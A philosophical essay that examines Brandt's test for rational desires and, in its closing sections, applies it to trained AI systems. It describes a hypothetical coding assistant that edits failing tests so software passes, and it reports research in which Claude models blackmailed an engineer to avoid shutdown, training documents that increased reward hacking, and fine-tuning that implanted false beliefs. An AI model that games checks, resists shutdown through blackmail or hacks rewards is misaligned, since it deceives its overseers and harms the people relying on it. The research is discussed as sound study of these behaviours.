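This is plausible about actions, but it doesn't apply to Owen's desire. It supports only actions that are rational "to a first approximation" (Brandt's phrase, quoted by Hubin), which are judged by the desires the agent already has. Fully rational actions require rational desires too. Suppose Owen can afford either another pen, which he wants with a strength of 6, or a trip to Lisbon, which he wants with a strength of 5. With his beliefs in order, he buys the pen. If his desire for pens would disappear under reflection, the fully rational choice is Lisbon.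 But he still has that desire, so an argument based on satisfying whatever desires he has favours the pen.

Perhaps he has a reason to get rid of his desire for the pen first. He would then go to Lisbon and satisfy a desire of strength 5 instead of one of strength 6, but he would have no unsatisfied desire left over. If he buys the pen, he will still wish he had gone to Lisbon. Whether he would be better off without the desire for the pen depends on whether it is better to have a desire and satisfy it or never to have it, and Brandt's appeal to satisfaction doesn't settle that.

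The woman who is afraid to go outside has a much better reason to change. She would get her holiday and probably wouldn't miss the fear. But she would benefit because the fear stops her from going, not because facts would remove it. A fear that survived any amount of reflection would keep her at home just the same, and so might a rational devotion to her garden.

Brandt therefore needs a connection between a desire's failing the test and its being harmful, and there is a plausible one. He expected desires to fail when they came from untypical cases or from other people's opinions, and such desires are often poor guides to what a person will enjoy. The professor who can't bear to leave Harvard may be turning down a job he would like. So a failed test is a reason to suspect that getting what one wants may disappoint, or that avoiding what one dislikes may be needless. But Owen can reasonably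 say that after two hundred pens he knows whether he enjoys them.

The remaining reason is discomfort. Brandt thought that people who realise they have irrational desires feel uncomfortable and want to remove the source, just as they do when they realise they have incoherent beliefs or unjustified fears. Hubin quotes him as saying that "people in fact prefer rational desires".

Many people probably do. But someone with inconsistent beliefs knows that at least one of them is false, and Owen may believe nothing false about pens. If the psychologist's verdict bothers him, it may be because "irrational" sounds like a criticism. The discomfort that is supposed to justify Brandt's new use of the word would then come from its ordinary meaning. Brandt kept evaluative language out of the reflection to prevent this sort of influence. In neutral terms, the verdict is that Owen would stop wanting pens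 if he thought about them a great deal in a certain way, and he might take that as a reason to avoid thinking about them that way.

Piper also objects that a dislike of incoherence doesn't show that it is rational to prefer coherent desires. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism* she describes the defence as an instrumental justification of an instrumental model of rationality, which anyone who rejects the model can reject too. This objection demands a lot of Brandt, because anyone who defends a standard of rationality has to use some standard to do so. The defence's real limitation is that it appeals to people's desires, so it works only for people who have those desires.

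Brandt knew this, and wrote that "If you are uninterested in happiness or avoiding dissonance, the 'argument' doesn't work." Hubin concludes that Brandt was only trying to show that most normal people have a reason, based on something they already want, to want rational desires. Advice about cholesterol likewise gives no reason to someone who doesn't mind dying early, and nobody thinks it worthless for that. But Hubin's reading leaves Brandt with a modest result for a theory meant to replace talk of what is good. Judith DeCew, whom Sennett quotes, doubted that people could even be persuaded to accept Brandt's conditions for a fully rational choice.

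### Changing what "good" means

Owen could ignore Brandt's use of "irrational" if it were only a technical term. But Brandt wanted people to say "rationally desired" where they now say "good", and people use "good" when they make up their minds. Velleman objected in his 1988 paper on Brandt's definition that changing the meaning of "good" while keeping its role in decisions would change how people decide, and that this change needs a justification.

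Suppose a fire service has a rule that it hires only fit applicants. "Fit" has always been vague, so a new manager defines it as being able to run a mile in seven minutes. The wording of the rule hasn't changed, but different people now get the jobs. To justify the new definition, the manager has to show that good runners make good firefighters, or at least better ones than the old guesswork produced, and not just that the old word was unclear.

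Brandt did point out that the old word was unclear, which suggests that people would not be giving up a working standard. This helps him somewhat, since a person may do better with a clear question than with a muddled one. But a clear question can still be the wrong one, as it might be if Owen decided between the pen and Lisbon by asking which costs less. To justify the change, Brandt has to rely on what he said about happiness and discomfort. Velleman's objection doesn't refute the reform, but it leaves the reform with only that defence to support it.

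Brandt could avoid the burden by giving up the word's practical role. "Rationally desired" would then report a psychological fact about someone, which people could ignore when making decisions, but the phrase could no longer replace "good". The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral words have a "prescriptive meaning" as well as a descriptive one, because people use them to guide choices. Sennett uses this against Brandt's claim that people can use "rationally desired" to make every identifiable point they make with "good". If guiding choices is an identifiable point, Brandt hasn't shown that people can make it with a purely descriptive phrase. If it isn't, Sennett suspects that Brandt counts as identifiable only what descriptive language can express, which would make his claim trivially true.

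According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt thought that people who call an action rational both describe it and recommend it. The word "rational" would then keep its practical role. But the psychologist can establish that Owen would lose his desire without recommending that he do anything. Someone who adds a recommendation needs grounds for it, and Owen was asking what those grounds are.

### An ideal of the person

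One answer is that the test describes a kind of person worth being. The title of Connie Rosati's paper "Brandt's Notion of Therapeutic Agency" (*Ethics*, 2000) contains a good name for this ideal. It suggests a person who examines their own desires much as a therapist would, looking for those distorted by some accident of childhood. The name also fits Piper's complaint that Brandt distinguished healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational ones from irrational ones. If she is right, the test may not show which desires are rational, but people may still have a reason to take it seriously, because most of them care about being psychologically healthy.

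An ideal of the person is itself a value, which is a problem for Brandt. He rejected objective theories of benefit, on which some things are good for people whatever they want, because such theories settle moral questions in advance. He wanted a definition that people with very different moral views could all accept. If his procedure already favours one way of living, he has also settled a question of value in advance.

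Brandt's test does seem to favour one view of how to live. Suppose a couple married three weeks after they met and are proud of never having weighed each other up. They think that a person who examines the causes of her love has already begun to withdraw it. Brandt would ask them to go over each other's qualities and their own histories, repeatedly and in detail. They might agree that this would weaken their love, and regard that as a good reason not to do it. They disagree with Brandt about how to live, and needn't be confused about any fact. The test's result can't settle the disagreement, because it is about whether to take the test.

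The couple wouldn't trouble Piper, who thinks that any rational discussion has to value thinking and self-scrutiny to this extent. Her point about discussion is fair, because the couple can't argue for their view without doing some thinking. But they can value thinking when they argue and still object to vivid, repeated self-examination as a way of treating love. Brandt's best course is probably to admit the value and defend it openly. He could say that people who never examine their desires are easily manipulated by advertisers and bullying parents, which is true and would persuade many people. But that would be an argument about what matters, and he had hoped to avoid such arguments.

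### Facts alone, or the person's own desires

Sennett reports Norman Daniels's objection that Brandt couldn't consistently meet two constraints he was trying to satisfy. The empiricist constraint, in Daniels's words, is that "justification in ethics must rest on facts and logic alone". The disalienation constraint is that a moral code must appeal to a person's actual or rational desires, so that nobody has to live by rules unconnected to any of these desires. Daniels also held, more generally, that both constraints conflict with any attempt to base morality on experience.

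The difficulty arises when a person's actual desires differ from his rational ones. A landlord might now care only about money, though after cognitive psychotherapy he would care about his tenants too. Brandt can use facts and logic to show that the landlord would then support a law against damp flats. The landlord can agree and remain unmoved, because this doesn't appeal to anything he wants now. Brandt could appeal to his present desires, perhaps by mentioning lawsuits, but the case for the law would then depend on a love of money that Brandt hasn't justified by facts and logic and that may fail his own test.

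Brandt's wording of the second demand makes this easy to miss, because it lets a moral code appeal to either kind of desire. An appeal to the landlord's rational desires therefore satisfies the demand as worded. Whether that appeal makes the law any less alien to him depends on whether he cares what he would want after the therapy, and Brandt conceded that some people won't.

Piper finds a similar problem in how Brandt used the test. In the second half of his book, he argued for a society whose moral code would produce the most happiness. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, she says he first restricted his audience to people acting on rational desires, and then to people whose rational desires are benevolent. She thinks these restrictions make the choice of such a society inevitable and leave the argument unable to persuade anyone else. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* reports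 Brandt's admission that selfish people would choose this society only inadvertently. Piper replies that an inadvertent choice hasn't been through the test at all.

Brandt can avoid inconsistency by claiming less. It is a fact that the reformed landlord would support the law, and this fact recommends the law to anyone who wants to act as their reformed self would. This meets both demands for people who have that desire, which may be most people. To everyone else, he can offer a true statement about their psychology but no justification. Daniels's charge succeeds if Brandt hoped to justify morality to everyone, but not if he had the more modest aim Hubin describes.

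### Losing a desire without having been wrong

The couple, the landlord and Owen all asked why the verdict should move them. One can also doubt whether the verdict is a criticism at all. Hubin thinks that Brandt's view seems more plausible than it is because it resembles good financial advice. He imagines a friend who wants to buy shares in a company called Megamotors to make money. The shares are about to crash. She ought not to buy them, and she would stop wanting them if she knew about the crash. This can make it seem that she ought not to buy them *because* she would stop wanting them.

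Hubin explains differently what is wrong with buying the shares. The woman wants them only for the sake of money, and they won't make her any. Knowing this would also end her desire, but the loss of the desire isn't what makes the purchase a mistake. To show that a reason to act need not depend on what reflection would do to a person's desires, he imagines another woman who wants a certain result and could get it through an action that has no drawbacks. She has no objection to the action, but because of an oddity in her nervous system, cognitive psychotherapy would never make her want to do it. She plainly has a reason to do it all the same.

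Both are cases of wanting a means, and Brandt was interested in what people want for its own sake. But they do weaken his position, because an intrinsic desire serves no further goal that could explain why it ought to go, which leaves only the fact that it would go. Hubin thinks this fact doesn't stop a desire from giving its owner a reason to act. If Owen can afford both his pens and Lisbon, and so can buy the pens without giving up anything else he wants, Hubin would say he has a reason to buy them for as long as he wants them.

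In the first chapter of *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard also argued that dwelling vividly on a fact can remove a desire without showing that anything was wrong with it. Squeamishness about tripe is a small example, but the problem can also affect desires that people admire. Suppose a hospice nurse who wants to look after the dying reflects on their suffering in detail every evening, and after some months feels only a wish to be elsewhere. What she thought about was true and concerned the work she wanted to do, but no one would conclude from her change of feeling that the dying aren't worth looking after.

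Brandt could reply that exhaustion, rather than the facts, ended the nurse's desire to help, and that she would want to help again after a month's rest. That would often be true, and in 1998 he listed the influence of a temporary state among the defects in a preference. He could add that she should also have reflected on the patients who were glad of her company. But some people may be unable to keep suffering vividly in mind and still want to be near it, even if they also reflect on the patients' gratitude. Brandt has to say that their desire to help was irrational. The nurse would benefit from knowing how she would react, and she might sensibly choose different work, but she would have learned about her own stamina rather than about whether helping was worth wanting.

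### Why facts and not drugs

Brandt might say that at least the facts changed her, not something arbitrary. Sennett asks why that should matter, since drugs and conditioning can also remove desires. Brandt drew part of an answer from learning theory. He could add that the effect of reflection on Owen's desire depends on what pens are like, while a drug would weaken the desire regardless.

A desire can be sensitive to facts without being correct or incorrect, though. Someone who laughs at a joke will probably stop laughing if a friend explains it to her six times. The explanations are accurate and specific to that joke, so they wouldn't spoil a different one, but they don't show that her amusement was a mistake.

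Beliefs are different because they can be false. If Owen believes that his train leaves at six and the timetable lists it at five, the timetable may cause him to drop his belief, but it also shows that the belief is false, or very probably false. If he keeps the belief anyway, he is at fault, and he can't defend himself by saying that the evidence failed to move him. Sennett found no argument that facts bear on desires in this way, and Hume would have said that there couldn't be one.

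Sennett therefore describes Brandt's test as objective only in its method. The facts are the same for everyone, but the test contains no standard for how a person ought to respond to them. Sennett cites the philosopher Kurt Baier, who held that calling someone rational usually implies that they meet a minimum standard in responding to reasons. Brandt's account has no such standard. If two collectors reflect on the same facts about pens, and one loses interest while the other doesn't, Brandt gives them different verdicts and says nothing more. Sennett thinks Brandt should at least have considered whether one person's response bears on the other's.

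Brandt had a reason for leaving the standard out. People differ, and it would be strange to tell a man that pens are bad for him because they bore somebody else. A theory on which each person's good depends on their own psychology avoids this. But saying that a belief wouldn't survive the evidence is a criticism because beliefs have something to get right, and without the standard, desires don't. Brandt's remark about rational desires confronting "awareness of the truth" makes them sound like beliefs that have passed a test, but if desires have nothing to get right, their survival shows only that they persist.

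### Two readings of the test

In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper distinguishes a democratic and an elite reading of cognitive psychotherapy. On the democratic reading, a desire is rational because it survives, for whatever reason. On the elite reading, which follows Mill's view of higher pleasures, a desire survives because the person recognises that it is rational.

Brandt took the democratic reading, which Piper calls "a fateful choice". It let him avoid claiming that any particular content makes a desire rational, but he then could not say what is wrong with the nurse's change of heart, or with a craving that survives any amount of reflection.

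On the elite reading, a desire's survival matters because it is evidence. A desire that lasts through careful reflection has probably lasted because the person kept seeing something in its object, just as a bridge that has carried lorries for fifty years is probably well built. Exhaustion or a deeply ingrained habit can make this evidence unreliable. The elite reading also gives Hubin's "should" a meaning.

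To do this, Piper says, Brandt would have needed to give an account of rational content and explain which facts and which logic a successful course of reflection requires. He would also have moved closer to Thomas Nagel, the American philosopher who argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* that recognising a reason can move a person to act without any prior desire. Brandt rejected that view because he held that belief alone never moves anyone.

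### Parfit's alternative

A philosopher who accepts that drawback can stop using the test as a definition. Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, holds that facts give people reasons to have desires. The fact that calling an ambulance might save someone's life is a reason to call one, just as fingerprints on a gun are a reason to believe something about who held it. It is also a reason to *want* to call one, even for someone who has no such desire.

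Parfit contrasts this with theories on which all practical reasons come from desires. In one version, people have a reason to do something if it might fulfil a desire they have now. In another, which he calls deliberative, they have a reason to do something if they would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating. He counts a fact as relevant if knowing it might affect the person's motivation, which is close to Brandt's definition. Brandt's proposal is of the deliberative kind, although he was assessing desires more than actions.

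Many economists and philosophers believe that reasons come from desires, and it may seem odd that they could all be wrong. Parfit answers that desire-based theories agree with his own about most cases, because most of what people want is worth having in some way. They disagree about why. On Parfit's view, Owen has a reason to buy a pen because he will enjoy writing with it, or because he would be distracted for weeks if he let it go. These facts depend on his desire for the pen, but the desire itself doesn't give him a reason. The theories can also disagree about how strong a reason is. If reasons come from desires, a stronger desire usually means a stronger reason. For Parfit, the strength depends on how much the thing is worth achieving, and people often prefer what is worth less.

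Parfit's account handles well the cases that are a problem for Brandt. The compulsive eater has a reason not to want the second cake, its effect on his heart, whether or not thirty years of reflection have reduced his appetite. The nurse's patients are in pain and afraid, which gives her a reason to want to help them even after she has stopped wanting to. In both cases Parfit can say that the person's desires have failed to respond to reasons, whereas Brandt can say only whether reflection changed the desire.

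Brandt would ask what it is for a fact to be a reason. Parfit admits that he can't define this. A reason for something is a fact that counts in favour of it, but "counts in favour of" just means "is a reason for". He thinks that some concepts, such as time and necessity, are too basic to explain in other terms. He also rejects every theory that identifies having a reason with some psychological fact. So he believes in the kind of non-empirical truth that Brandt dismissed in 1963.

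Hubin also rejects Brandt's test, but he doubts that Parfit's position is any better. Parfit claimed earlier that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring, and Hubin calls this a bald assertion. Hubin doesn't deny that things can be desirable in themselves, for instance morally or aesthetically. But each of these judgements appeals to a standard outside the person's own desires, and there are a great many such standards. For any set of desires, someone can construct a standard that condemns it and, if the set is consistent, another that approves it. To show that a desire is irrational, Parfit would have to show that reason requires everyone to accept his particular standard.

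This is a serious demand, and Parfit's appeal to a basic concept doesn't meet it, because people who share the concept of a reason can still disagree about what is a reason for what. But the demand is less damaging than Hubin suggests. Hardly anyone needs an argument to see that a patient's pain counts in favour of relieving it, whereas no one could take seriously a standard by which only prime-numbered pens are worth owning, however easy it is to construct. Parfit can say that reasoning about basic matters, including what counts as evidence, always ends in judgements we accept without further argument. Brandt wouldn't have accepted this, because he distrusted judgements that feel obvious, since a person's upbringing can make nearly anything feel obvious. He devised his procedure partly to find out which desires owe their strength to upbringing.

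Parfit still has a use for something like that procedure. If facts give people reasons, people need to have the facts properly in mind before they can respond to them, and going over them vividly is one way to do that. Suppose Owen spends a month of evenings thinking about his pens and at the end no longer wants any more. For Brandt this is enough to show that the desire was irrational, but Parfit would want to know whether Owen had noticed anything about pens that gave him a reason to stop wanting more.

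## Whether a trained AI system's goals could be tested this way

Brandt wrote about people, but his test can apply to any learned tendency that facts might change. AI systems have such tendencies, and their developers would like to know which ones are accidents of training. Suppose a hospital uses an AI coding assistant to maintain its appointments software. When the software fails an automated test, the assistant often edits the test, unasked, so that the software passes. The hospital might wonder whether the assistant would keep doing this if the facts about missed appointments had their full effect on it.

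A trained system's goal here is a stable tendency to bring about a certain kind of outcome, and people infer it from what the system does. The hospital therefore doesn't have to decide first whether the assistant feels or wants anything.

### Where a model's tendencies come from

The assistant runs on a language model, a program whose parameters (billions of adjustable numbers) determine how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, using a program that slightly adjusts the parameters after each passage to make the words that came next more probable. They then fine-tune the model on sample conversations. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, the parameters stay the same until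 somebody trains the model again.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" for the stable tendencies that result from training, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. The hospital's assistant may have acquired its habit through reinforcement learning. If its score depended on passing tests, editing a test would sometimes have raised the score as much as repairing the program. This process is similar enough to conditioning to make Brandt's approach worth trying.

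Tendencies can also come from text. In staged scenarios, Claude 4 models from the AI company Anthropic sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat, while the scenarios had the model use tools and act on its own. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Brandt might have called a tendency learned from fiction an artificial desire, one that a culture instils without much experience of the thing desired.

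The blackmail looks instrumental, though. In one sample, the model had the goal of serving American interests, and its reasoning included the point that a shutdown would end its ability to do so. The hospital could adapt Brandt's 1970 test for intrinsic desires to check whether its own assistant's habit of editing failing tests is instrumental. It would tell the assistant that nobody will read the test results and that nothing depends on them. If the assistant still edits failing tests, passing tests is something like an intrinsic goal for it.

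### Reflecting in a conversation or training on the facts

When Brandt's smoker thinks about his lungs, the thinking itself is supposed to weaken his desire a little. Brandt's method needs reflection to produce this change, but in a language model reasoning and learning are separate processes. The hospital can give the assistant the facts in a conversation and have it reason about them at length, but its parameters will stay the same. Fine-tuning the assistant on documents about hospital software does change its parameters, but the training only adjusts the model to predict the documents better, and the model doesn't weigh anything up during it.

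Both procedures can use the same available information. Brandt also required that a fact affect desires through its content, which is why reciting multiplication tables doesn't count. Researchers can apply this condition to fine-tuning by comparing documents that share a topic but make opposite claims. Hu, Wright and colleagues did this for reward hacking in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025). Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by violating its intent, much as the hospital's assistant does. They had a model write two sets of documents, one in which Claude often hacks its rewards and one in which it never does. Words connected with reward hacking were about equally common in both, so if the two sets have different effects, the difference probably comes from what the documents claim.

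Repetition makes sense only for fine-tuning, because its effects accumulate. The hospital could state the facts ten times in one conversation, but the next conversation would start from the same parameters, so a hundred conversations would amount to a hundred first reflections. When fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues went through each set of documents three times. The sets contained 92 million and 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), and most of the change in behaviour came within roughly the first 59 million. This looks like the levelling off that Brandt wanted, at least for one kind of document.

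Nobody knows whether a language model has anything like images or feelings, but vividness doesn't require them if Brandt defines it by a fact's effects on everything except the desire under test. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured something very similar, which they call belief depth. (Researchers in this field usually say a model believes a claim when it behaves as if the claim were true.) They fine-tuned a model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents that gave the usual temperature for baking a cake as 450°F instead of the correct 350°F. Then they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules of a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.

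They did this for 24 false facts, and compared fine-tuning with putting the fact into the prompt as persuasively as possible. Both methods usually got the model to use the fact in these indirect tasks. When the researchers challenged the fact, for instance by having another model argue against it for four turns, beliefs from the prompt often didn't last, but most of those from fine-tuning did. The exceptions were some beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

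This evidence suggests that fine-tuning makes a fact register more deeply than conversation does. The hospital would have an easier job than the researchers, because its facts would be true and the model would already know many of them. Some of Slocum and colleagues' tasks are also better tests of vividness than others. Frank, the smoker who states his risk as flatly as his postcode, could estimate the number of smokers' funerals as well as anyone. The risk isn't vivid to him, and that shows in what he does, so the oven code is a better sign of vividness than the estimate.

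Conversation allows better timing than fine-tuning, because the hospital can bring up the facts when a test fails and the assistant's habit comes into play. Fine-tuning documents usually present the facts apart from any task.

Brandt also excluded reward and punishment. Fine-tuning on documents meets this condition more or less automatically because it doesn't score the model's behaviour, as reinforcement learning does. Evaluative language is much harder to exclude, because the model learned its vocabulary from writing full of praise and blame, and "hack" is already a criticism. Prestige is also hard to exclude, especially in conversation, because developers train assistants to follow instructions and work out what people want. If the hospital mentions patients who missed their scans, the assistant may stop editing tests because it takes the remark as a hint from the person in charge. Brandt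 would not count that change, just as he would not count the cellist giving up fame because her teacher thinks it vulgar.

The remaining part of the test is whether a goal survives reflection on the facts. After a conversation, the hospital has to specify whether it is testing the assistant with the facts in its prompt or the one that starts work the next morning without them. Fine-tuning produces a lasting change that can be measured, but later training can undo it.

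### What reasoning changes

Kaplan's experiment shows how much reasoning can change a model's answers without changing its disposition. He fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. He then asked them 180 questions about whether they would take resources they didn't need and 180 about whether they would accept being stopped, and gave them 35 plainly harmful requests. He also measured the models' internal activity along directions that other researchers had linked to particular traits.

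In Llama, the answers and the internal readings got worse together as the harmful share rose. In Qwen, the internal readings also got worse, but the model still answered like one trained only on correct advice when three quarters of the advice was harmful, and its answers changed only at 90%. When Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning and asked again, the answers shifted steadily with the harmful share, in line with the readings.

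A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the shift. Kaplan checked whether the model was forming bad plans in its reasoning and then covering them with a good answer, and found that the reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers. This looks like a small success for reflection, since the model behaved better after thinking. But Brandt wanted reflection to change the desire itself, and here the tendency came back as soon as the thinking stopped, so the reflection had changed an answer and not a goal.

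Kaplan also filled the reasoning phase with meaningless text, which hid roughly half as much of the shift as real reasoning did, though he is less certain of that estimate. Brandt would have to exclude this part of the effect for the same reason he excluded the multiplication tables. A researcher who saw only that a model behaved better after "reflecting on the facts" could easily credit the facts with an improvement that any pause would have produced.

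One could object that the model has two dispositions, one for answering at once and one for answering after reasoning, and that neither is more truly its own. The internal readings are some evidence for Kaplan's description, because they changed even when the answers given after reasoning didn't. But the objection matters in practice, because if the hospital always runs its assistant with reasoning on, the disposition that matters to patients is the one that appears after reasoning.

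*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared the values that models express with and without step-by-step reasoning, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values. Reasoning shifted the expressed values of every model tested. In models trained to follow instructions, the shift pointed consistently towards a human reference profile; for GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 9.2 degrees away from that direction. In models with only the initial training on text, the shifts were more scattered, and the angle for one of them was 17.3 degrees. The largest increases were in hedonism (0.056) and achievement (0.047). The models received no facts about hedonism, so it is hard to see these shifts as corrections. They may only reflect the kind of writing in which people reason step by step.

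It also isn't clear that a model has one set of values to begin with. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) inferred models' preferences between values separately from short answers and from long arguments. In models that had only been pretrained, the two sets of preferences were very weakly correlated. If a model favours honesty over loyalty in a short answer but does the reverse in an essay, we can't say that writing the essay changed its preference.

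Long exchanges between models seem to produce less change. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played characters with values drawn from an international survey and talked to one another repeatedly. The paper compared each character's values in the first two conversations with its values over the whole series. Gemma-4-E4B's characters drifted most, changing in 6.4% of cases on the stricter of two criteria. However, these values belonged to characters the models were playing, so their stability doesn't show what the models would do outside those roles.

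Slocum and colleagues tested whether reasoning could weaken false beliefs that fine-tuning had implanted. They had Qwen3-32B think critically about six false facts, for up to 30 steps, for an imaginary working day, or for as many as 1,200 tokens. None of this consistently weakened the beliefs. In one transcript the model acknowledged that baking at 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little incentive to criticise what they firmly believe. They did not test values. But if reasoning doesn't reliably weaken even a false belief that conflicts with much of what the model knows, the hospital shouldn't expect much from asking its assistant to think harder about a habit that contradicts nothing it knows.

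### What training on documents changes

Fine-tuning leaves a lasting change, but the change has an odd relation to the facts. Training on a document of n words reduces a quantity called the loss, which is

L = −[ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂) + … + ln p(wₙ)]

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the word in position i after reading the words before it. Suppose a document reads "When the booking system failed, forty patients missed their scans", and the model at first gives "patients" a probability of 0.2. That word adds 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.22.

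This resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule in that learning closes a gap between what was predicted and what occurred. But in Brandt's theory the gap was between the shouting that the man with the board game expected and the quiet Sunday he got, whereas here it is between the words the model predicted and the words on the page. The formula doesn't include the habit of editing tests. That habit changes only if the updates that make the text more probable also happen to shift the parameters behind it, which can occur without any conflict between the habit and the facts.

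So training on a document can have effects that have little to do with what the document gives reason to believe. *Research note on negated reward hacking* mentions evidence that fine-tuning a model on documents that call a claim false can make the model believe it. Kaplan recounts an experiment by Betley and others in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it assert, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. If the hospital's assistant edited fewer tests after training on facts about appointments, the hospital couldn't assume that those facts caused the change.

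Fine-tuning a model on a fact may also fail to change its other beliefs correctly. A forum post, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, used readings of internal activity to track how an implanted fact affected other beliefs. In a model with 3 billion parameters, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but so did unrelated ones that should not have changed. A model with 8 billion parameters kept its unrelated beliefs but didn't always adjust the related ones. Brandt assumed that a person who dwells on a fact will connect it with what else they know, but fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this.

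Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that describing a behaviour can change it. They trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a persuasive technical review of a phone, where exaggerating its features counted as a hack. In their largest model, the rate of hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents in which Claude hacks, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents in which it doesn't. In Haiku, a separate model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first kind of training and fell to 2.9% after the second. However, one model in the series showed no increase, and another showed no decrease.

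These numbers measure conduct, so the documents changed more than what the models reported, but it is less clear that they changed a goal. Hu and colleagues also searched the models' private reasoning for signs of aiming at reward. In the largest model, such reasoning rose from 0.5% to 7.3% of responses after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, but it also rose to 2.2% after training on those in which it doesn't. They think the second rise happened because some of those documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. In those responses the model seems to have behaved better as a means to a high score. Its belief about how to get reward had changed, while its interest in reward had, if anything, grown. This resembles the case of the skier who stops caring about snow when she learns that her trip is off, since she wanted snow only as a means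 to skiing. Brandt's test was for desires for things wanted for their own sake.

The documents also described Claude, and the models were Anthropic's own. A model that learns to predict text about what Claude does may start to behave that way, just as a boy who keeps hearing that he is the class clown may start to act like one, although nobody has told him anything about the merits of clowning. The hospital's documents would therefore have to not mention AI systems and cover only software and patients.

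Most of the effects faded with further training. After realistic versions of the later stages, the models' attempts to overwrite the tests that graded their programs fell from 0.09% of cases (against 0.02% for untreated models) to no measurable rate. Smaller differences in flattery and reward hacking sometimes remained. But in another experiment, models that had seen the documents in which Claude hacks showed little reward-seeking after a round of ordinary training, then much more than other models when the researchers put them in an environment that encouraged cheating. Some effect of the documents had apparently survived the training undetected, much as an extinguished fear can return in a new place.

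### Goals with no mistake behind them

Suppose the hospital carries out the procedure properly, the facts register fully, and the assistant still edits as many tests as before. Brandt would have to call its goal rational. But the goal may have survived only because it never depended on a mistake. The man with the board game had an outdated connection that experience could correct. If the assistant's training rewarded passing tests, editing a test really did bring a reward, and no facts about patients contradict that history.

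Ending the rewards doesn't weaken the habit either. In a person, extinction would usually weaken it in time, and Brandt counted on reflection to speed this up. A deployed model with fixed parameters can edit a million tests without reward and be just as likely to edit the next one. Unless someone trains it again, it has no process of extinction for reflection to imitate.

A good tendency could also fail Brandt's test. If the documents in which Claude hacks had been accurate reports of how AI systems often behave, training on them would still have made the models cheat more. Their reluctance to cheat would then not have survived repeated exposure to true and apparently relevant facts, but few people would conclude that the reluctance had been a mistake. The hospice nurse who lost her wish to help raises the same difficulty, though in her case Brandt could suggest that she was tired.

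### Training that gives reasons

Developers have a more direct interest in whether a model can learn the reasons for behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant had behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts using instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training on the transcripts. The rate fell to about 3%, although the assistant had behaved well in both sets of transcripts.

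They did even better, for the amount of text, with transcripts in which a user described their own ethical dilemma and the AI, facing no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of the staged temptations. This result counts against applying Brandt's timing condition to fine-tuning, since the model improved most efficiently on material that never put it in the tempting position. The content of the advice also mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document describing the character Anthropic wants it to have, the rate was 19%.

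The same team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, many of them about ordinary conversations. When the collection was large enough, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike most of the effects Hu and colleagues had found.

Brandt couldn't count any of this as cognitive psychotherapy, because the transcripts and stories are full of evaluative language and the constitution carries the authority of the company that wrote it. The work is closer to Parfit, who wanted people to respond to the considerations that count for or against an action. But a model can become more likely to produce good reasons without its conduct depending on them. Researchers could test this by training another copy on transcripts with the same good conduct but equally fluent, irrelevant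 reasons, such as that blackmail uses a lot of electricity. If that also brought the rate down to 3%, the quality of the reasons would have made no difference.

It is easier to judge what the training changed than why. The model had acquired more than a form of words or a narrow habit, because the scenarios measured actions and the advice transcripts looked nothing like them. By contrast, training directly on temptations lowered the rate of misconduct in those scenarios but did not improve the model's behaviour in a broader assessment. If Kutasov and colleagues had tested only the scenarios, they could have mistaken a habit of refusing one kind of temptation for a change of goal.

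OpenAI has a similar aim. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values because instructions won't cover every situation. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new training methods to help models learn these values and will share results later. The document is therefore evidence of what OpenAI wants, but not yet of the effects of any training.

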